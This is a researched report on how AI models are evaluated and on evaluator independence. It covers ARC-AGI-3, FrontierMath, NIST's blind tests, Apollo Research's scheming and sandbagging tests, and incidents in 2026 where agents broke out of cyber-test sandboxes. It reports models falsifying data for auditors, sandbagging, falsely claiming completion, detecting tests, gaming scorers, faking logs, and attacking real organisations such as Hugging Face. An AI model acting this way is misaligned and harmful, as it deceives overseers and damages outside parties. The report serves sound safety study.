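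Astra's 62.7% can be compared with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored under the same kind of conditions, so Astra is far better than its predecessor at learning unfamiliar games with minimal help. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the improvement in the model with the effect of the harness.

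The 99.9% score is evidence of what Astra can do when a customer uses the features OpenAI sells with it. It doesn't show that Astra is better than a competitor's model, which might also improve with better memory. According to TNW, Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The claim that Astra needs fewer actions than people also comes from runs with the Provider Adapter harness. In those runs, at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

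The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with human players, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But the foundation cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's software carries from one turn to the next, whereas with the Standard harness, everything the model carries forward is in visible notes. Being able to read a model's reasoning helps the foundation catch leaks, and is how it found its evidence about Gemini 3.

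Neither score shows that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human can. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra has AGI, and noted that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

The foundation accepts donations and computing credits from AI companies. Its policy bars sponsors from influencing tests or seeing private games early, requires staff and board members with a personal interest in a company to withdraw from decisions about it, and sets a deadline for publishing results. These rules are sensible, but the foundation does not always follow its policy, which also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All twelve Astra runs cost more. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calls Astra "the best model we’ve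 ever tested". But on launch day the foundation published the lower score next to the higher one, though it could have left the lower score out to please OpenAI.

### OpenAI's rules for choosing a harness

In its May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations, OpenAI had already distinguished three kinds of claim and recommended a different harness for each.

| Claim | Recommended harness | Example |
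|---|---|---|
| The system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible set-up that a capable user would choose | Astra's 99.9% |
| One system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance | Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% |
| The safeguards withstand attack | A set-up that produces the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question | UK AISI's expert attacks on GPT-5.5's safeguards |

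The ARC-AGI-3 examples came after the playbook but fit its categories well. OpenAI does not say which harness suits a test of misalignment, which measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

The playbook has a strong case for asking evaluators to run a baseline through Codex when they test for a dangerous ability, because OpenAI knows which settings matter and outside evaluators may not. If a harness makes a model lose its plan, the evaluator may report that the model cannot do something that any paying customer could get it to do. Two ordinary settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, and larger token budgets had a similar effect in AISI's cyber ranges.

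However, the request also gives OpenAI some influence over how its own models are tested. If OpenAI changes Codex between two tests, a model's score may change even though the model and the tasks are the same. Evaluators who follow OpenAI's advice on elicitation may also stop looking for other methods. OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models, but Codex was designed around OpenAI's models, so a competitor's model might do worse in it than in its own company's software.

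The request is reasonable as a minimum for capability tests, because an evaluator can always add a stronger harness. Codex is harder to defend as the only harness in a comparison between companies. An evaluator could guard against most of these problems by fixing the version of Codex in advance, also running its own harness, and publishing both results. ARC Prize now similarly reports results from its two harnesses separately.

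### FrontierMath and OpenAI's claim to the problems

The developer's influence came through the harness in ARC-AGI-3 and through the tasks in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In FrontierMath, the model receives a problem and returns an answer, with no simulated world. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created the benchmark and announced it in November 2024.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record FrontierMath score in December. Epoch then disclosed the funding but not who owned the problems or could see them. In January 2025, the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement. By 21 January, Fortune had covered the dispute in *‘Manipulative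 and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025), which described how OpenAI's critics had seized on it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also admitted that the contract had never prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

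Epoch said in its LessWrong reply that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using the problems to choose which version of a model to release or which harness to use.

The 50 held-out problems were meant to provide the check, but Epoch was still finalising them when the dispute broke out. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

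Fifty held-out problems can reveal only a large distortion. Suppose a model solves 90 of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has (36%) but only 12 of the 50 held-out ones (24%). Even if the two sets were equally hard and nothing improper had happened, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 12 points about one time in ten. The held-out set is also less secret than ARC's semi-private games are meant to be, because OpenAI has the problem statements and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

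Epoch AI promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about funding and access from the start. Its *Our funding* page now lists its donors, including Coefficient Giving, which granted $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. This disclosure lets readers judge the conflict of interest, but it does not change OpenAI's ownership of the original problems.

Epoch controlled the writing of the FrontierMath problems, but 42% of them still had errors. It addressed these in a corrected version released in June 2026 and presented in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure. If all the errors had been of this kind, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. The true effect may have been much smaller, since some errors may not have affected the scoring.

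Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, because few people could see the problems and notice wrong answers. ARC Prize can partly address this by paying members of the public to play its private games, although two people completing a game only shows that it is solvable. FrontierMath problems need specialists to check them, and each additional specialist increases the risk of a leak.

### NIST's tests on blind data

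The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to separate ownership of the tasks from both the developer and the tester. It launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. According to NIST (2026), data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models for testing. NIST hosts the data, runs the tests and publishes each model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty.

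A hospital could use such a service to find out which model reads its scans best without giving the scans to any AI company. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive government material. If a developer hands over its model, the test data never has to reach the developer's servers, which largely removes the leakage problem that ARC Prize manages by contract. Participation is voluntary, though, and the companies with the most valuable models may be the least willing to hand them over.

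The programme is still very small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons), 10,000 on identifying genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. In each, the model receives text and an image and answers in text. At launch NIST had results for one example model, and it warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. None of the tests involves an agent acting over many steps. If NIST adds such tests, it will have to decide what the agent may remember between steps, as well as keep the data secret.

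## Apollo Research: testing models that recognise a test

Even when a developer has never seen the test data, as NIST intends, its model may notice that it is being tested. This is a serious problem for a test of honesty, because a dishonest model would have a reason to behave well during the test. It usually matters less for a mathematics benchmark, since recognising the test does not help a model solve it.

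Apollo Research specialises in tests of this kind, mainly for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Apollo says it works with all the leading AI companies on tests before release. Its *Scheming research* lists, among others, assessments of Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

### Giving a model a motive and an opportunity

Apollo Research puts models in situations where deception would help them reach a goal, because asking a model whether it would deceive anyone reveals little. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations, and broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. It also sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on a test, to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 was deceptive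 less often than OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

In an invented example, an evaluator tells an agent to keep a factory running and gives it a file of emissions readings, some above the legal limit. A simulated auditor then asks for the readings. The agent has a motive to lie because reporting the true readings might close the factory, and it can edit the file before sending it. The scorer only has to compare the figures the auditor received with the originals.

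Apollo found that goals in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) significantly influenced how much GPT-5 deceived. Some of Apollo's prompts stated very strongly that the model had only one goal. Such wording makes deception easier to provoke, but few customers would write it, and it may signal to a model that the situation is artificial.

Even if the agent in the factory sends the true readings in all 100 runs, the result is good evidence of honesty only if the agent believed the auditor was real. Otherwise, it shows how the agent behaves when it suspects a test. A bad result can also be misleading. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that a model may show misaligned behaviour for reasons other than scheming, such as a tendency to give researchers what they seem to want.

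A model can also behave differently in tests without intending to mislead, for example because it has picked up habits from prompts that look like test prompts. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that an evaluator who sees only the model's behaviour during the test cannot distinguish this fragility from a deliberate strategy. Running the same scenario more times therefore cannot settle which it is.

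### The GPT-5.5 sandbagging test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove the tested ability through further training or to block the model's release. GPT-5.5 therefore had a reason to get answers wrong. Apollo also ran a version without that reason.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on any of Apollo's sandbagging tasks. According to OpenAI, it answered 100% of the questions correctly in two question-and-answer tests, with and without the incentive to underperform. In a third test, which gave it a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%.

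Apollo then read the model's intermediate reasoning from the third test. In 52% of the runs with the incentive, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% in the counterfactual version. In some of its reasoning, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval".

The contrast between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive itself revealed the test. This is a problem for Apollo, which cannot test whether a model sandbags without giving the model a reason to.

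The two figures still allow a rough check on whether the model did worse when it showed no suspicion, assuming that both cover the same runs:

- wrong answers with the incentive: 100% − 99.6% = 0.4% of runs
- runs without clear signs of awareness: 100% − 52% = 48%
- highest possible error rate in those runs, if all the wrong answers fell there: 0.4 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.8%

GPT-5.5 therefore answered correctly in at least 99% of the runs in which it showed no clear suspicion. This is more reassuring than the 52% figure alone, provided the model hadn't noticed the test in the runs where it didn't mention one. OpenAI is similarly cautious, concluding that there was little behavioural evidence of sandbagging but good reason not to read too much into the result.

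Across all of Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's runs showed such awareness, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. In 29% of runs on an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. This result is easier to interpret than the sandbagging scores, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test would, if anything, have lied less.

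Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it was compared with, and later reached much the same conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the earlier models also recognised some of the tests. If all the models behaved better under observation, comparing them would not reveal it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, identifies the evaluator as Apollo and the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and criticises the treatment of this decision as a procedural footnote. Apollo was right not to publish a pass it did not believe in, but its decision left the public without an assessment from Apollo.

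### How well models tell tests from real use

A model's own remarks give a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, because it may notice a test without mentioning it. Researchers can get closer to an upper bound by asking the model directly to distinguish test material from real material, because it probably recognises more when prompted than it notices unprompted.

Telling a model that it is dealing with real users does not work well. In the experiments on performative misalignment, models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated. With no system prompt, their estimates were about as high or higher.

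For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical detector, on the internal states of six models to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. The probe scored above 0.7 for every model, so the internal states of all six reflect the difference to some extent, though this doesn't show that the models act on it.

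A 2025 project by Apollo and OpenAI tested whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and counted covert actions, in which the model strategically misrepresented, omitted or concealed something important. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested. In the opposite experiment, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. At least for o3, an ordinary test would have considerably understated how often the model deceives when it is not thinking about being tested.

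Awareness doesn't always have this effect. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 during tests of biology knowledge, the scores stayed about the same, so there was no sign that the model had been holding back. A model that suspects a test may also misunderstand it. The news site Forkast reports that in about 70% of one model's attempts to game an Apollo sandbagging test, the model was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring.

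### What an outside builder gains and lacks

A model tested in the same kind of environment its developer used for training may recognise the style of the prompts or the layout of the files. This is less likely with an outside evaluator's private scenarios. But a model can also infer that a situation is artificial from general clues, such as incriminating evidence that turns up too conveniently. GPT-5.5 recognised Apollo's scenario although OpenAI had not built it.

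The developer has its own advantage because it can see how people use its models. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4 and removed identifying details. It then had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each conversation and used software to label the replies. Apollo cannot do this without OpenAI's data.

By comparison, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the realism of their tests in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* against 20 conversations from the public WildChat collection and 20 coding sessions that research fellows had shared with them. Their team included staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, so even researchers with good industry connections may have little real data to work with.

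Separating the evaluator from the developer therefore reduces one source of test awareness but can make another worse. A developer could share privacy-protected logs and let the evaluator write the scenarios. The evaluator should choose its own sample of logs, because a developer that picks them also decides what counts as normal use.

### Making simulated tests more realistic

Ahlqvist and colleagues worked with Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, tests another. The auditor follows a short instruction about what to look for, invents a situation and plays the user and the tools. The researchers added a procedure called critique refinement:

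- The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result.
- A copy of the model under test criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
- The auditor revises each draft twice, and the copy chooses between the old and new versions.
- The best versions compete in a knockout, and the winner goes into the test.

They then showed pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, to the model under test and asked it which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time.

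| Model under test | Ordinary audits chosen as more realistic | Audits with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

These are clear improvements, but the models still recognised most of the audits, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recognised nearly all of them. The team also ran coding tests inside ordinary products such as Claude Code, so that the model saw the same instructions and tool descriptions as in real work. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure for coding from 9% to 21%, but GPT-5.5's only from 0.1% to 3%. The two methods together worked better than either alone.

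The more realistic audits tended to drift from their purpose, because a realistic office contains fewer temptations than a test. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism kept to the aim of the test only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A model trying to avoid detection could also deliberately give bad advice. An evaluator could use a different model as the critic, but that model might not know what the tested model notices.

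Greater realism also changed which faults the audits found. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. It did this less in the realistic versions, which put less pressure on it and let it contact a human. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic versions because it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused blunter ones. A less realistic scenario can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

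Ahlqvist and colleagues compared critique refinement with using a similar amount of computing power to run audits of 235 turns instead of 30. The longer audits provoked more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. The researchers prefer them for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which rarely seem to game the tests, but prefer critique refinement when evaluators fear that a model is gaming them.

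Replaying real conversations avoids invented situations, but OpenAI acknowledges that usage changes over time and that the original circumstances are hard to reconstruct. A new final reply also shows little about how an agent would act over a long task, and ordinary logs contain few opportunities for serious sabotage.

### Reading reasoning, internal states and real use

An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning can discard or separately analyse runs in which the model mentions a test. Apollo found the problem with GPT-5.5 this way. However, this method misses unstated awareness, which can be more common than stated awareness. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the rate of stated awareness was 0.8% and the rate of unstated awareness was 6.5%.

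Finding unspoken awareness requires examining the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in a contrived blackmail scenario, sampled 50 points from each response and used a tool called an activation oracle to describe in words the model's internal state at each point. It counted the model as aware in a response if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a test, and a very high proportion of responses met this criterion. Anthropic then suppressed the signals of awareness through steering, which means changing the activations directly. Spoken awareness almost disappeared, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common.

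Anthropic's counting rule probably overstates the problem. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2% of points, and these errors were independent, the rule would flag about 64% of responses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) from a model that was never aware of being tested. The 2% is invented, and errors within one response are unlikely to be fully independent. An evaluator would need to know the oracle's error rate before relying on the absolute figures. The drop after steering is better evidence, because Anthropic measured both conditions the same way.

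Observing a model in real use avoids the pretence, but by then misbehaviour can already do harm. It also provides weak evidence about rare events. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, it would take about 3 million interactions without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in a million. The builder of a simulation usually knows the right answer in advance, but someone reviewing real use would have to recognise each failure without it, from logs that belong to the developer.

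Each remedy makes up for some weakness of the others, so an evaluator would ideally combine them. But all of them except writing better scenarios depend on access that the developer controls.

### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo wrote its May 2026 appeal with AVERI, an institute for AI auditing. It argues that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects any test in which they see only a model's outputs. This goes further than the evidence, since suppressing awareness did not change Opus 4.6's biology scores. It is more convincing for tests of deception, where the o3 experiment found a large effect. Apollo asks AI companies and governments for three things:

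- evaluators should get at least the raw reasoning, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the activations
- if a company uses steering to reduce awareness in its own tests, outsiders should get an equivalent service
- in general, outsiders should get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well

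The last request is the strongest, because it concerns methods the company already uses and considers useful. However, an evaluator that relies on the developer's steering tool gives up some technical independence. Apollo could reduce this problem by following IEEE's rule for shared tools. It would first try the tool on a model that Apollo had trained to misbehave only when the model does not recognise a test, and check whether the misbehaviour appears.

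In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels that cover information and time as well as the model. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Questions and answers, raw reasoning, versions without safety training, filters that can be switched off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, summary of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
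| AL2 ("grey-box") | Further training on the evaluator's data, the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Full access to activations and to the safety filters, more flexible further training | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and think companies could offer AL2 today. Apollo's minimum includes activations, which are part of AL3. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

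Evaluators have sometimes received less than even the first level requires. Apollo and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators usually need longer than that to make good use of deeper access.

### Developers' security objections

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator could misuse a model that lacks safeguards, or leak a way around the safety filters. Someone who sees the probabilities of possible next words can work out parts of a model's design, and an evaluator that works for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Setting up secure access also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release.

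Charnock and colleagues answer that a company can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators analyse it through a controlled interface. The company can also issue temporary accounts, record every action, require confidentiality agreements and provide rooms for reading documents on site. To save staff time, it can follow a common standard and appoint one person to coordinate the work. They concede that some technical protections still need to become more efficient and less cumbersome. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer tests on the company's premises but considered them unfeasible at the time, so they examined how to secure remote ones.

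Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, compare the risks in more detail for RUSI, a British defence and security institute. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each type of access would help someone carry out each type of attack or cause an accident. Part of their matrix looks like this:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
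|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals carries the highest risk, and that asking the model questions is among the least risky types of access, though someone could still use the answers to train a copy of it. The ratings are only indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project and also decides how much access to give evaluators, which is a possible conflict of interest.

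The categories are too broad to determine what access Apollo should get. "Reading the model's internals" covers both copying the weights, which are the model itself, and viewing a few activations through an interface. "Changing the model's internals" covers both retraining the model and using a switch that suppresses awareness. Apollo mostly needs the narrower form of each, so the "high" ratings probably overstate the risk of meeting its requests. Hurel and colleagues also use the same three access levels as Charnock and colleagues but put raw reasoning in the second level instead of the first, so a company that promises "AL1" may or may not be offering raw reasoning.

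Hurel and colleagues also recommend safeguards such as automatic account expiry, secure computing environments that prevent data export, and reviews of evaluators' queries. Most of these would not affect the results, but the reviews could, because a developer that reads the queries to look for theft also sees the scenarios and could later train a model to recognise them. An evaluator could reduce this risk by having a third organisation keep the full records and release them to the developer only if there are signs of misuse.

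## The breaches of 2026: test environments that were not sealed

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that AI agents had broken into real companies and tried to deceive real people during cyber evaluations. A developer (OpenAI), a contractor (the security company Irregular) and a government body (the UK AI Security Institute) each ran one of the test environments where containment failed. Developers who hesitate to give evaluators deeper access worry about what people might do with a model, but in these cases the models caused harm themselves.

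### OpenAI's own environment

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs it in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep each agent away from the internet and OpenAI's other systems. The company switches off its cyber classifiers for these tests to find out the most a model can do, so containment has to make up for the missing safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the isolation had an important exception, because agents could install software through an internal service they all shared.

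In July 2026, agents used this service to communicate with each other and reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials, private code and some internal data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

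Faulty tasks contributed to the attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the scorer. They soon had a shortcut that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

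OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene:

- 26 May: agents in training runs reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team notices such access and the use of a message board.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop.
- 5 July: after the shared service breaks down, responders find that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it.
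- 7 July: cyber evaluations resume.
- 8 July: agents reach the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- 19 and 20 July: another internal alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. It failed to act on the June alert rather than missing it, since the tool worked and staff found the right evaluation. Staff also linked the activity to a message board, yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed. A single company can therefore have the same gaps in responsibility as two companies under contract.

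### What METR could see

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

Redwood Research, which also published the findings, lists seven questions that the investigators and OpenAI had agreed on. OpenAI proposed one of them, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The company also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI studied the training on its own and found that cheating had increased during the runs that produced the research model,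 but outsiders have not checked this finding.

The investigators could not query the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether the collection was complete, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

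Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict, but it would probably have required OpenAI to let confidential transcripts leave its systems.

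OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. However, METR edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, which it had not done in its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR also acknowledges that when making judgement calls in drafting, it considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, but this is the kind of pressure that managerial independence, as IEEE defines it, should prevent.

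The investigation still produced findings that differ from OpenAI's account. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, whereas METR thought they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Hiding the solutions better would not deter an agent that is trying to learn how the scorer works. OpenAI also reported that the agents' attempts to falsify records of their actions had not affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found small, successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different records, or if OpenAI did not count the small falsifications METR found.

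According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would want a full inquiry to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. This could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report, wants investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. The comparison is fair, since an airline cannot choose which questions the board asks about a crash. If investigators don't get that independence and access, the commenter argues, lawmakers should consider requiring companies to submit to such investigations after serious incidents.

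### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found that across six of these runs, the earliest from April, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the access.

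A spot check would probably have missed these runs. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶). For a 95% chance, it would have had to read about 55,000. To find rare failures, an evaluator therefore needs software to screen every run and people to read the runs it flags.

All six runs used an environment belonging to Irregular. Anthropic supplied the models and a prompt stating that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Claude did not have to break out of the environment, and according to Anthropic, it used only basic techniques against its targets.

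It is harder to establish who was responsible for the connection. Anthropic attributes it to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and does not say which of them was supposed to close it. Neither checked every path to the internet beforehand or watched the runs as they happened. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible for finding improvements but does not establish who should have done what. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the AI companies pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular emphasised that nothing had escaped from a sandbox and that it had no open issues.

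Other developers had used Irregular too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta disclosed on 6 August that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside service. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison. Most of the victims have not been publicly named, so some of these cases may involve the same victim. In one of Anthropic's cases and in OpenAI's, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which suggests that one badly chosen name affected both developers.

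Some reports blamed Irregular for too much. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* claimed that all the incidents revealed so far involved Irregular's test environment, but the Hugging Face attack started in OpenAI's environment and the British incident started in AISI's. The Record correctly separates the three.

The Next Web calls the shared contractor a single point of failure. As a hypothetical illustration of what sharing changes, suppose that any test environment has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault in a given year, and that four developers each need one.

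- With four separate contractors, the chance that at least one developer is affected is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the chance that all four are is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.
- With one shared environment, both chances are 10%.

On average, 0.4 developers are affected either way. Sharing makes a fault less likely to occur at all but much more likely to affect every developer at once, and a pause for repairs then interrupts all their tests. One repair also helps them all, if everyone learns of the fault. This seems to have partly worked. Anthropic told Irregular about the breaches on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. But Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, and any tests that Irregular ran for other clients during the next four days could have had the same open connection.

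Developers have reasons to share a contractor despite this risk. Few companies can build good cyber tests, and identical tests make models easier to compare. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 and counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. Irregular's resources and experience did not prevent the error. An open connection can also spoil the result, because a model may score well by looking up something that was meant to be out of reach.

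### Open internet access at the UK institute

AISI had deliberately opened its environment to the internet so that its agents, which had to attack simulated networks in a cyber range, could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

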